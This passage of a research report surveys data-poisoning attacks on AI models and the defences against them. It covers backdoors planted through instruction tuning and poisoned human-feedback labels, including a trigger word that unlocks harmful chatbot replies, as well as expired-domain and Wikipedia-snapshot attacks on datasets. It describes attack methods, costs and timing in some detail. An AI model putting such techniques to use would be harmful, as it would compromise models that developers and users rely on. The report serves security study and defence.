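An insider who can read the whole dataset can choose which examples to alter. In Blanc's analysis, this choice nearly doubled the error an attacker could force on a predictor with fixed answers. An outsider can also read a public dataset, but can rarely edit the most useful examples.

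An insider can also delete honest examples that contradict the poison. Suppose 50 correctly labelled heron photographs in a bird dataset happen to have a white square in the corner. An outsider who wants the model to associate the square with "pigeon" would have to add more than 50 poisoned photographs to outnumber them. An employee could delete all 50 and add only a few poisoned ones. Deletion is also hard to detect afterwards, because the remaining photographs show no sign of it.

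Filters are also less of a problem for an insider, since an employee may be able to change them or add examples after they have run.

The evidence is mixed on whether controlling the order of the data gives an attacker a major advantage. Souly and colleagues tested this in their Llama fine-tuning experiments by placing the poisoned examples at the beginning, at the end, or at random positions.

| Position of the poison | Result at the end of fine-tuning |
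| --- | --- |
| Scattered at random | The most effective arrangement |
| All at the beginning | Mostly ineffective, because the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor |
| All at the end | Effective with 100 or more poisoned examples, but not with 20 |

The researchers were surprised that 20 poisoned examples failed to plant the backdoor when they came at the end, because 20 were enough when they came first. With less clean data before the poison, the attack needed fewer poisoned examples. The researchers suggest that clean fine-tuning moves the parameters to a place from which the backdoor is harder to learn, but say they have no good explanation.

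Placing poisoned examples late worked even less well when the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, a common practice, because the last examples barely changed the model. An insider who controlled the learning rate could keep it high, but one who controlled only the order would have done best to shuffle the data, which is no better than what an outsider gets when their examples arrive at random.

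Which training stage an attacker poisons probably matters more than where in that stage the poisoned data appears. Poison from a web page has to survive all the training after pretraining, while someone with access to the last stage can add poison with little or no clean training after it.

### Writing examples for instruction tuning

Many people have access to only part of the training process. In instruction tuning, a developer fine-tunes a model on many tasks, each with a written instruction, an input and the correct output. Contributors may write whole examples but cannot control anyone else's.

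Wan and colleagues tested what such a contributor could do with a phrase like "James Bond". They wanted the model to judge any text containing the phrase as positive, whether the task was to rate a film review or to spot a threat. They trained models based on Google's T5, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. They inserted up to 400 poisoned examples into five of these datasets. 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of the training data.

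They chose the examples by imagining a very simple model that gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. If the correct answer is "positive", a training example raises the weight of "James Bond" most when the phrase appears many times and the model wrongly expects the text to be negative. They therefore scored each candidate text x as

φ(x) = Norm(count(x)) − Norm(p(x))

where count(x) is the number of times the phrase appears, p(x) is the probability that a trained language model gives to "positive", and Norm rescales each to run from 0 to 1. The best examples mention James Bond repeatedly and sound negative. The attacker computes p(x) on a model of their own, so they don't need access to the victim's.

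The researchers then tested the poisoned models on negative texts from 13 tasks that were not in the training data.

| Poisoned examples | Labels | Negative texts with the phrase that the model called positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Wrong | 92.8% |
| 100 | Correct | 55.6% |
| 200 | Correct | 71.6% |
| 400 | Correct | 77.6% |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't change. The correct-label rows matter for a contributor who supplies only the input, such as a customer who writes a prompt that a company's staff then answer. Wan and colleagues point out that an attack using correct labels still works if the victim provides the labels. Such a customer would have to get 100 well-chosen prompts into a small dataset, and even then the attack was much weaker on the smallest model, at 24.8%.

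In their second, more ambitious attack, they tried to make the model fail at any task, including summarising and answering questions, when the trigger phrase appeared. They trained on 756 tasks and tested on 119 others. The most effective poisoned examples had the trigger phrase as the output, and the poisoned models often responded to the phrase with a single character.

Here the attack's effect depended heavily on the number of poisoned tasks. With 756 poisoned examples spread over 36 tasks, adding the phrase to a test input lowered scores by 43 to 46 points. With the same number of examples in only two tasks, it lowered them by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 points for a clean model. A person who contributed one or two tasks to an open collection would have gained almost nothing from hundreds of poisoned examples. They would have needed to contribute to dozens of tasks, perhaps under several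 names.

Wan and colleagues also tested defences. A briefly trained model tends to predict the outputs of poisoned examples badly, so a developer can rank the data by prediction error and discard the worst examples. Removing 6.3% of the training set this way removed half of the poison. After retraining, the attack's success rate fell from 92.8% to 35.2%, and accuracy fell by 3 percentage points. The defence became less effective with longer training, because the model eventually learned the poisoned examples too. After six passes through the data instead of two, the developer would have had to discard 53.2% of the training set to remove half of the poison.

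Stopping training early helped for the same reason. After two passes the attack worked only 21.4% of the time, but the model was 4.5 percentage points less accurate than after ten. These defences could work against a contributor, but they don't protect against the person who runs the filter or decides when to stop training.

### Choosing the more harmful reply

Annotators who compare replies have a different kind of access. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator writes a prompt, reads two replies from a model and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much a person would like a reply. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model so that its replies to a set of prompts score higher on the reward model.

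*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a dishonest annotator in this process. The annotator writes harmful prompts that end in a secret word and, when asked to choose the less harmful of two replies, picks the more harmful one. The goal is a chatbot that answers any harmful request if the word is present and otherwise refuses.

The annotator controls the prompt and the label, but the model writes the replies. To simulate this, the researchers took about 42,500 comparisons that people had made for Anthropic, added a trigger word to some of the prompts, and swapped the preferred and rejected replies for those prompts. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

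The reward model was easy to corrupt, but the finished chatbot was much harder. Poisoning only 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy at identifying the less harmful reply from 73.3% to 42.5% when the trigger word was present. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was scoring the more harmful reply higher more often than not. Without the word, its accuracy stayed at about 74%.

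| Poisoned share | Poisoned comparisons | Reward model's accuracy with the secret word | Backdoor in the finished chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 430 | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 38.2% | Only for a single topic, or with a second pass of PPO |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | about 4,250 | 27.2% | Yes, and stronger |

In the PPO stage, the attacker no longer labels anything. The language model has to produce a harmful reply on its own before the corrupted reward model can reward it, and a model that has learned to refuse may rarely produce one. More poisoned data helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident in its mistake and by training the language model on more prompts with the secret word. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates some bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

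Knowing the rest of the data helped this attacker little. The researchers tried poisoning only the comparisons where one reply was much more harmful than the other, as an insider who could read everything might. At most of the poisoning rates they tested, this corrupted the reward model about as well as poisoning randomly chosen comparisons. The choice of secret word also made little difference, and a single dollar sign worked.

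Rando and Tramèr say that controlling 5% of the data may be impractical. Whether it is depends on how a company divides the annotation work. If 20 annotators each do an equal amount, one dishonest annotator controls 5% of the data. If there are 200, ten would have to cooperate to control the same share.

The experiment also made the attack easier by assuming that nobody checked the labels, that the person who wrote a prompt also judged the replies, and that the developer used the same prompts to train the reward model and the chatbot. Rando and Tramèr say this matches the published account of how Anthropic collected the data. They note that a company could have a different annotator judge the replies. A dishonest annotator could then still write the prompts but couldn't mislabel the replies. Checking only for harmful content wouldn't catch the poison, because annotators are supposed to write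 harmful prompts so that the model learns to refuse them.

It is unclear whether the 5% matters as a rate or as a number of poisoned examples. When the researchers ran PPO twice over data with 3% poison, the model trained on about 2,550 poisoned prompts, more than the 2,130 in a single pass at 5%. The backdoor was still weaker, which they take as a sign that the rate matters more than the number. But the second pass only repeated the same prompts, and the reward model in the 3% run was less thoroughly corrupted. The total number of comparisons was also fixed, so the rate and number of poisoned comparisons changed together. Souly and colleagues note that none of the earlier work they review on fine-tuning and human feedback tested how the mix of clean and poisoned data affects success. In their own supervised fine-tuning experiments, the number mattered most, but those experiments didn't include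 RLHF.

### Supplying whole preference pairs

Many developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, for example with DPO. Someone who supplies a whole dataset of such pairs has more control than Rando and Tramèr's annotator, because they can write both replies in addition to writing the prompt and choosing the preferred reply.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 language models on poisoned preference data in eight scenarios. The attack's effect had a log-linear relationship with the poisoned share, which means the results form a straight line when one of the two is on a logarithmic scale. These models showed no obvious level below which poison does nothing, unlike Rando and Tramèr's chatbots, which changed noticeably at around 5%. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant, and some effects spread to triggers that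 weren't in the poisoned data.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted the same training process to the case where a developer uses a poisoned dataset. 10% of the preference pairs trained the model to express a negative view of AI when a prompt touched on the subject, even if the user hadn't asked for an opinion. DPO made the model do this more often on new prompts while its score on a standard benchmark still improved, so a developer who checked only the score would have had no reason to reject the data. But the models learned to rank the attacker's preferred replies above the others more reliably than they learned to write such replies. Rando and Tramèr saw a similar gap between the reward model and the chatbot.

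Both results suggest that poisoning preference data is a less efficient way to plant a specific behaviour than the fine-tuning attacks in which the attacker writes the answer. A 10% share is also a lot for one contributor to control, though not for someone who publishes the whole dataset.

### Ordinary users who rate replies

Chatbot users can often rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If the developer trains on these ratings, anyone with an account becomes a kind of annotator, able to write any prompt and judge the reply without an interview or a contract. Rando and Tramèr warn that checking preference data would become harder if developers automatically used feedback from millions of untrusted users, but their experiments don't simulate this.

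How worrying this is depends on whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the ratings or a fixed number of them, which is still unresolved. Suppose a developer collects a million honest ratings. If 5% of all ratings must be poisoned, the attacker has to submit about 52,600 bad ones. At 50 ratings per account, that takes more than 1,000 accounts, and the developer might well notice. If the attacker instead needs only the 2,130 poisoned comparisons used in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, 43 accounts would be enough.

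A developer can defend against either attack in ways that don't apply to web pages. It can see which account submitted each rating, limit how many it uses from one person, and ignore new accounts. It can also use ratings only to find weak replies, then have its own annotators judge those replies. A dishonest user then affects which examples the annotators see, but no longer sets the label.

### Fewer people, more access

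The differences between these attackers are easier to see side by side.

| Power | Owner of a web page | Contributor of instruction data | Preference annotator | Outsourced trainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write the input | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Write the output the model learns from | Yes, for plain text | Yes, unless staff write the answers | No, only choose between two replies | Yes |
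| Be sure the data gets in | No | Only if the maintainers accept it | Usually, unless a checker rejects it | Yes |
| Delete other people's examples | No | No | No | Yes |
| Set the order or the learning rate | No | No | No | Yes |
| Edit the model's parameters | No | No | No | Yes |

Insiders, contractors and annotators are the most dangerous attackers, but there are few of them and their employer or client knows who they are. A company can restrict who edits the data and record every change, so if it finds a poisoned example, it may be able to trace the person responsible. The owner of a poisoned web page is harder to trace because they may be anonymous and in another country.

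People with this much access also have the least need for poisoned data. An employee who wants to stop a training run or plant a backdoor may find it easier to change the code or the parameters than to write hundreds of misleading examples and hope that the model learns from them. In October 2024, for example, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project's model. Press reports on its later lawsuit against the intern described unauthorised changes to code, which fall under what NIST calls source code control, not data poisoning.

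Data poisoning makes more sense for annotators and contributors, who can influence the model only through its data. They outnumber engineers and often work for another firm, so the developer may know little about them. Their work enters training at a late stage, and Souly and colleagues found that dozens of malicious examples could be enough to poison a model during supervised fine-tuning.

Souly and colleagues say that the feasibility of infiltrating fine-tuning contractors is less well studied than that of tampering with the public web. Wan and colleagues, like Rando and Tramèr, measured how much poison a dishonest contributor or annotator would need to supply. Neither group measured how hard it is to get hired, receive enough of the work and get past a second person's checks.

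## Buying expired domains that datasets still point to

Nobody vets the person who buys a lapsed domain name, whereas a dishonest annotator must be hired by the developer or one of its contractors. If a dataset links to an image on that domain, the buyer decides what later users of the dataset will download from that link. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning and measured how much of ten real datasets an outsider could have controlled this way.

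### How the picture changes while the caption stays

The attack works on distributed datasets, whose users download the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the maintainer did. Maintainers publish only a list of URLs because the images are expensive to store and can raise privacy and copyright problems. LAION-5B's images, for example, would take up several hundred terabytes.

Nobody owns a domain name permanently. The owner leases it and has to keep renewing the lease, and if they stop paying, anyone else can take it over. For the birdwatcher's blog, the attack would go like this:

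1. A maintainer's software finds the heron photograph and adds its address to the dataset with the caption "Grey heron at the weir". The maintainer doesn't publish the photograph.
2. The birdwatcher loses interest in the blog and lets the domain lapse.
3. A stranger buys the domain and puts a picture of a pigeon at the photograph's old address.
4. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives a pigeon with the caption "Grey heron at the weir".

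The attack is called "split-view" because the maintainer and later users see different versions of the same dataset. The buyer doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download will reach their server for as long as they pay for the domain.

Buying expired domains is also an old trick. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier cases in which attackers used them to take over email addresses, show advertisements, or spread malware through scripts that other websites still loaded.

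### What the attacker knows and can change

The attacker in this threat model is relatively unskilled, has little money and knows nothing about the dataset beyond its public list, which they can't alter. Carlini and colleagues exclude attackers who can break into a working website or tamper with unencrypted traffic, since those abilities would only make the attack easier.

The threat model also assumes that victims don't check whether the image they receive is the one the maintainer saw, and the whole attack depends on this assumption.

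The attacker can't change the captions but can read them. An attacker who wants as many images as possible would buy the domains with the most listed images per dollar. An attacker who wants to change what a model learns about herons would look for expired domains whose images have "heron" in the caption.

### What $1,000 would have bought

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in each dataset in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres in different places. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it in the domain name system (DNS), to avoid counting a website that was briefly offline.

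They called an expired domain buyable if at least one registrar, a company that sells domain names, offered it for sale in August 2022. They left out names held by squatters, who buy domains to resell them, because these purchases are often slow and expensive. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated what share of each dataset $1,000 would buy. The last column below gives that share as a number of images.

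| Dataset and release year | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Approximate number of images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi (2022) | 2,266 million | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang (2022) | 1,272 million | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
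| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 0.10 million | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| PubFig (2010) | 0.06 million | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

These are the figures in the revised paper's table. Its text still gives an older range for the buyable share, 0.02% to 0.79%.

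Carlini and colleagues conclude that older datasets are easier to poison. The three oldest had the largest shares of their images on expired domains, but the share doesn't always rise with age. COYO-700M, from 2022, had a larger expired share than CC-3M, from 2018.

The percentages also make the small datasets look more exposed than they are. For $1,000, an attacker could buy control of about 190 images in PubFig or about 747,000 in COYO-700M. If an attack needs the same number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the dataset, as the language-model backdoors seemed to, the large datasets were much better value for an attacker.

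At Google's prices in July 2023, $60 a year would have bought domains hosting 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). The price is this low because some domains host thousands of the listed images. If a domain costs $12 a year, $60 buys five, and each would need to host around 8,000 LAION-400M images. Spending 17 times as much on LAION-400M would have bought at least five times as many images, but not necessarily 17 times as many, because an attacker would buy the domains with the most images per dollar first.

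Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains. In a 2023 talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini said the purchases gave the team control over 0.01% of each dataset. The purchases also prove that a stranger could take over a lapsed domain and receive the dataset's traffic, whereas finding the domain on a price list wouldn't prove this.

### Exposed on the day of release

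The August 2022 measurements came too late to cover anyone who had already downloaded the older datasets. Someone who collected LAION-400M in 2021, for example, received whatever its websites were serving then. This raised the question of whether a brand-new dataset would be safe.

COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, while Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper, and they checked it the same day. An attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of the images for less than $1,000. The maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the dataset, and some of the domains they visited early on had expired before they published the list, so even the first person to download it could have received poisoned images.

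### Counting downloads from the attacker's side

Buying these domains helps an attacker only if people are still downloading the images. To check whether they are, Carlini and colleagues bought domains from each of ten datasets, choosing the three available domains with the most images and three others at random. They recorded every request to these domains for twelve months, starting in August 2022. They didn't poison any data, and their server answered each image request with a "not found" error. A notice on each home page offered to return the domain to its former owner, but no one accepted.

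The server received about 15 million requests a month, or six a second. Many came from search engines and other automated visitors, so the researchers counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it met two conditions:

- It requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six.
- At least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset.

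In a typical month, 2,401 IP addresses requested CC-3M images, but only 64 met both conditions. The rule misses anyone who splits a download across several machines, so it probably undercounts. The paper's table is more conservative, listing at least 29 downloads of CC-3M a month, compared with ten for LAION-400M and seven for LAION-2B-en. In total, Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, although they give the period as six months alongside that total and twelve months elsewhere.

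A dataset lists its addresses in random order, and many of the visitors requested the images in exactly that order, which is hard to explain unless they were downloading the dataset. Some finished in a few hours, while others took weeks. About 77% of the traffic also carried an identifying string built into *img2dataset*, a free program by Romain Beaumont that has become the standard tool for downloading these datasets.

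The billion-image datasets had fewer downloads than some smaller ones, partly because people seldom want the whole list and instead use subsets such as LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. Someone who downloads only a subset doesn't meet the 90% condition but can still receive the poisoned images in it. The count is therefore a less reliable measure of exposure for the largest datasets than for CC-3M.

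### No sign that anyone had done it

The opportunity had existed for years, so Carlini and colleagues thought it plausible that someone had already used it. They looked for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and were now serving different images.

They started with CC-3M because they had a copy of the original images. Only one domain with more than ten images fitted the description. A squatter had bought it and served an advertisement in response to every image request. A stricter comparison, which flagged any change to a file, found two more domains that seemed to have new owners, but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse and then renewed it, and had saved the images in a different format.

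LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original images, so the researchers compared numerical summaries of them. By August 2022, nine months after the version they used as a baseline, 183 million images had changed by this measure, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious.

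The researchers claim only that they found no evidence of an attack. A few thousand domains is about 0.1% of those with changed images, and a small attack on a few well-chosen captions wouldn't be among the 700 largest. The CC-3M result is more reassuring, but it leaves out domains with ten images or fewer. Both searches also ended before the paper made public how cheap the attack was.

More than 40% of the images in LAION-400M changed in under a year for ordinary reasons. A change on its own is therefore hardly suspicious, and an image replaced by an attacker could easily escape notice.

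### One picture under a thousand borrowed captions

Someone who buys an expired domain can choose the images it serves but has to use the captions the dataset maintainer recorded. In the earlier experiments by Carlini and Terzis, the attacker wrote the captions as well. Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attack could work by changing only the images, using LAION-400M and a model of the same type as CLIP.

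CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers and learns to give an image and its caption similar lists. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph's list with the lists for words such as "apple" and "heron", then picks the closest. The attacker chooses a word, such as "apple", and an unrelated picture. They then find 1,000 images that have the word in their captions and are hosted on domains available to buy, and replace all of them with the picture. During training, the picture repeatedly appears with captions about apples, so the model learns to give it a list similar to the one for "apple".

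The researchers did this for ten pictures, each with a different word, and made sure that the domains for all ten would cost no more than $1,000. They replaced the images only in their own copy of the dataset. For each picture, the 1,000 replacements were 0.00025% of the data. (The paper's appendix has an extra zero in this figure.)

They also tried to make harmless pictures register as unsafe. The image generator Stable Diffusion comes with a filter that blocks a picture if the picture's list of numbers is too close to those for certain sexual concepts. The researchers paired a harmless picture with 1,000 captions that LAION's own data marked as unsafe, and again did this for ten different pictures.

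| What the attacker wanted | Replaced images per picture | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gives the picture a chosen wrong label | 1,000 | 60% |
| The safety filter treats the picture as unsafe | 1,000 | over 90% |

The 60% for the first attack is six pictures out of ten. With so few pictures, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 26% and 88%. For the second attack, the main text gives "above 90%", while the appendix gives 90%, or nine out of ten. Training a model of this kind is expensive, so the researchers trained only one and ran all 20 attacks on it together. Its training data therefore contained 20,000 poisoned images, or 0.005% of the dataset.

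A thousand images is far more than the three pairs that Carlini and Terzis needed to change the label of one image, but this dataset was more than 100 times as large. As shares of the data, the two attacks are much closer, at 0.00025% and 0.0001%. This could mean that the share of poisoned data matters for this kind of attack, perhaps because accurate captions about apples counteract the poison. But Carlini and colleagues didn't try fewer than 1,000 images, so 50 might have been enough. Existing captions are also likely to be less effective than ones the attacker writes, since a caption that contains "apple" may be about a phone.

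The experiment doesn't cover backdoors or account for deduplication. Software can easily find a thousand copies of the same picture, so a developer who removed duplicates after downloading the images would delete nearly all of them. The copies wouldn't stand out in the raw data, though. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicates in LAION-5B.

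### A fingerprint for every image

Checking cryptographic hashes is a simple and complete defence against split-view poisoning. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Altering even one pixel of an image changes the fingerprint completely, and there is no known way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The maintainer calculates each image's fingerprint while building the list and publishes it beside the address and caption. The user's software recalculates the fingerprint after downloading the image and discards the image if the two don't match. Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote the study, explained to IEEE Spectrum that users can check this way whether they have received the image the maintainer listed.

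In the heron example, the dataset would contain the fingerprint of the original photograph. The stranger could still buy the blog's domain and serve a picture of a pigeon, but the user's software would discard it because its fingerprint wouldn't match. The user would end up without the heron photograph, just as if the domain had lapsed and nobody had bought it.

The defence is expensive because websites change their images all the time. They shrink them, crop them or save them in a newer format, and the fingerprint can't distinguish any of this from an attack. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of CC-3M from 2018 and downloaded it again in 2023:

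| CC-3M images | Number |
| --- | --- |
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Online and identical to the original | 1.1 million |
| Online but changed | 1.8 million |

A user who kept only images with matching fingerprints would lose 1.8 million of the images still online and end up with a third of the original dataset. An attacker could have bought about 2,600 images for $1,000. For each of those, the check would discard nearly 700 others, almost all of them presumably harmless. Because of this kind of loss, the maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional, since many of their users would prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

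A perceptual hash gives similar-looking images similar fingerprints, so it tolerates shrinking and cropping. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, but Carlini and colleagues don't consider them a meaningful defence because an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's.

A cryptographic hash protects against a new owner of the domain only if it covers the image and was computed before the domain changed hands. LAION-5B's maintainers at first published hashes that covered the text of each address and caption but not the image, so they could not be used to detect a swapped picture. If a maintainer computes the hash after a stranger has bought the domain, it will match the stranger's picture. Carlini and colleagues published their own hashes for the datasets for which they had original or nearly original copies.

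The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy pointed out that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and concluded that it revealed no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. They also named MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three datasets that came out after the first version of their paper and still had no hashes. An attacker could buy control of at least 0.01% of each for $1,000. The reviewers were right that the attack breaks no existing defence, but people who use datasets without integrity checks are still exposed to it.

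### Hashes that nobody checks

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to offer SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. FaceScrub and PubFig already had them. But hashes protect only users who check them, and when the researchers looked at the six most popular download scripts for each of these two older datasets, only one of the twelve checked hashes by default. Another could check them if the user ran a separate program.

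They also added an option to *img2dataset* that checks each image's SHA-256 hash against the maintainer's. This could have protected most users at once, but as of October 2026 the option is still off by default, so the program calculates and stores each hash without comparing it. The documentation recommends the comparison to people who want to be "extra safe", and warns that it also removes some good images.

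The largest public list has the same gap. In *DataComp* (2023), Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues describe CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image addresses with captions. They included a SHA-256 hash for every image and described it as a safeguard against data poisoning. But DataComp's download instructions, which rely on the same program, don't mention checking the hashes, so users can check them only if they know to look for them.

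Other researchers use checks that would miss a replaced image. *Theia* (2026) rebuilt part of Incidents1M, a labelled image dataset whose maintainers published only addresses. Its software guarded against incomplete downloads and error pages disguised as images, but would accept an intact image of the wrong thing. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) drew 10,000 examples from the replacement for LAION-5B and confirmed that each address still responded, as an attacker's server would. Such a check slightly favours the attacker, because it removes addresses on expired domains that no one has bought and keeps the rest.

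Security agencies have recommended using hashes to detect tampering with training data since at least May 2025, when the NSA released *AI Data Security*, written with the FBI and agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the guidance also warns about attackers who take over expired domains and repeats the $60 figure.

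That figure is several years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the domain count. More of the listed domains have probably expired since then, but squatters may have bought some of the best ones. People still download from the lists. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a recent attempt to download 372 million of DataComp's images, 76.1% of which were successfully retrieved. An image can vanish from a website whose owner still pays for the domain, so the missing quarter isn't an estimate of what an attacker could buy.

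Withdrawing a dataset doesn't necessarily remove its old addresses from use. LAION took down LAION-5B after researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and in 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed. The new version still has about 5.5 billion image addresses with captions, and more of the websites they point to will close each year.

### Copies the new owner can't reach

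Buying an expired domain lets an attacker change only later downloads. If a laboratory saved its own copy of LAION-400M in 2021 and has reused it since, a domain bought in 2022 can't affect that copy or any model trained on it. This probably protects many of the most experienced users, but the attack can still affect newcomers and anyone else who needs a fresh copy.

The attack also doesn't work on datasets whose maintainers store and distribute the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) takes this approach partly because other people can change what a web link leads to. Its maintainers could do so because they believed all the images were in the public domain. Most web images are under copyright, which is one reason maintainers publish lists of links instead of the images.

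*MONET* (2026) distributes about 104 million images as files, including 46.3 million from LAION-2B-en and 18.5 million from COYO. Its users never contact the original websites, so an attacker who buys a domain after the MONET team downloaded the images can't change what users receive. But if an attacker already owned one of the domains at the time of the download and the team didn't notice the substituted image, that image stays in the collection even after the attacker stops paying for the domain.

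## Editing Wikipedia just before it is copied

Unlike the buyer of an expired domain, someone who puts false text into a Wikipedia article often loses control of it within minutes, because another editor undoes the change. In the second half of their study, Carlini and colleagues argue that a few minutes can be enough, because developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which keep whatever was on each page when it was copied.

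Suppose Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, will copy the article on grey herons into a snapshot at 9:00. At 8:50 a stranger adds a false sentence, and at 9:05 an editor removes it. The sentence was live for only 15 minutes, but it stays in the snapshot permanently, and developers who use that snapshot will train on it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

Wikipedia forbids automated programs from scraping the live site and offers regular copies of the whole encyclopedia instead, which encourages developers to use these snapshots. An attacker therefore only needs to know when Wikimedia will copy the text, not when any particular developer will download it.

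### Predicting when an article's turn would come

In 2022, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each copy took nearly a day, so knowing the date wasn't enough to time an edit that might last only minutes. But the software always sorted the articles by ID number, divided the list into sections, and ran a separate process through each section in order at a steady speed. Wikimedia also published live progress reports, so anyone could see when a copy had started.

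If one snapshot reached the heron article nine hours after it started, the next one would probably take about nine hours too. Writing s for the time a snapshot starts and t for the time it copies a given article, the prediction is

t_next ≈ s_next + (t_last − s_last)

The snapshots didn't record t_last, so the researchers worked it out from Wikipedia's public list of edits. If a snapshot contains Monday's edit to the heron article but not Thursday's, the software copied the article between those two edits. That range is too wide to be useful, but edits to nearby articles in the queue can narrow it. If the snapshot includes an 8:40 edit to an article just before the heron article in the queue, the software copied the heron article after 8:40. If the snapshot lacks a 9:20 edit to an article just after the heron article, the software copied the heron article before 9:20.

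Carlini and colleagues then fitted a straight line to these ranges for each process. On average, the line's estimate was at most 27 minutes from the true time. Predicting the next snapshot from the last one usually added an error of up to about 30 minutes, partly because snapshots were gradually speeding up. They added the two errors and estimated that an attacker could usually have timed an edit to within an hour.

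### How long bad edits last

Adding false text to Wikipedia would be the most accurate way to measure how quickly editors remove it, but the researchers thought this would be unethical and made no edits. They collected every edit to the English edition from January 2021 to June 2022 and searched the editors' comments for words that usually mark a reversion, such as "revert" or "rv". They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it. When a reversion actually undid an older edit, this assumption underestimates how long that edit lasted.

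When editors reverted an edit, they did so within five minutes about half the time. But about 32% of reversions took more than an hour, which is longer than the attacker's typical timing error, and about 10% took more than a day.

These figures cover every kind of edit that someone undid, including honest mistakes and disagreements between editors. Obvious vandalism probably disappears faster than average, while a slightly wrong number in a long article probably lasts longer. The figures exclude edits that nobody undid, which would suit an attacker best.

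### Too early or too late

An attacker's edit can miss the snapshot because the software has already copied the article, or because an editor undoes the edit before the software copies it. Making the edit earlier reduces the first risk but increases the second, so the researchers looked for the time that best balanced the two.

The researchers also didn't know exactly when the software copied each article, so they counted an edit as successful only if it would have stayed in place for the whole period when the copy could have been made. If the software copied the heron article between 8:40 and 9:20, an edit made at 8:30 had to last at least 50 minutes. They counted an edit at 8:45 as a failure, even though the software might not have copied the article until 9:10.

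Let a be the number of minutes by which the attacker shifts every edit from its predicted copying time. The estimated success rate is the average, over all articles, of

B(a) × (1 − R(a))

where B(a) is 1 if the edit comes before the earliest possible copying time and 0 if it doesn't, and R(a) is the probability that an editor undoes it by the latest possible copying time. The best value of a gave an average of 0.065. This is the source of the claim that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia.

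Counting doubtful cases as failures makes this estimate low, as does assuming that the attacker tries each article only once, since a determined attacker could restore the text after an editor removed it. On the other hand, the researchers chose the best a with hindsight and left out Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit and its bans on misbehaving addresses. They say these limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker below 6.5%.

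These limits matter because the 6.5% is a success rate per attempt. To poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia, an attacker would have to edit every article. English Wikipedia has more than six million, so this would take about 70 edits a second for a whole day, and editors would probably deal with the damage in bulk.

A smaller attack is more plausible. At the same success rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take about 3,850 edits. That is still a lot of edits to make from accounts that Wikipedia can block, and editors would probably remove the random text used in a gibberish backdoor faster than the average bad edit. Someone who made 100 subtle changes to articles on one subject could expect six or seven to reach the snapshot, and might not attract much attention.

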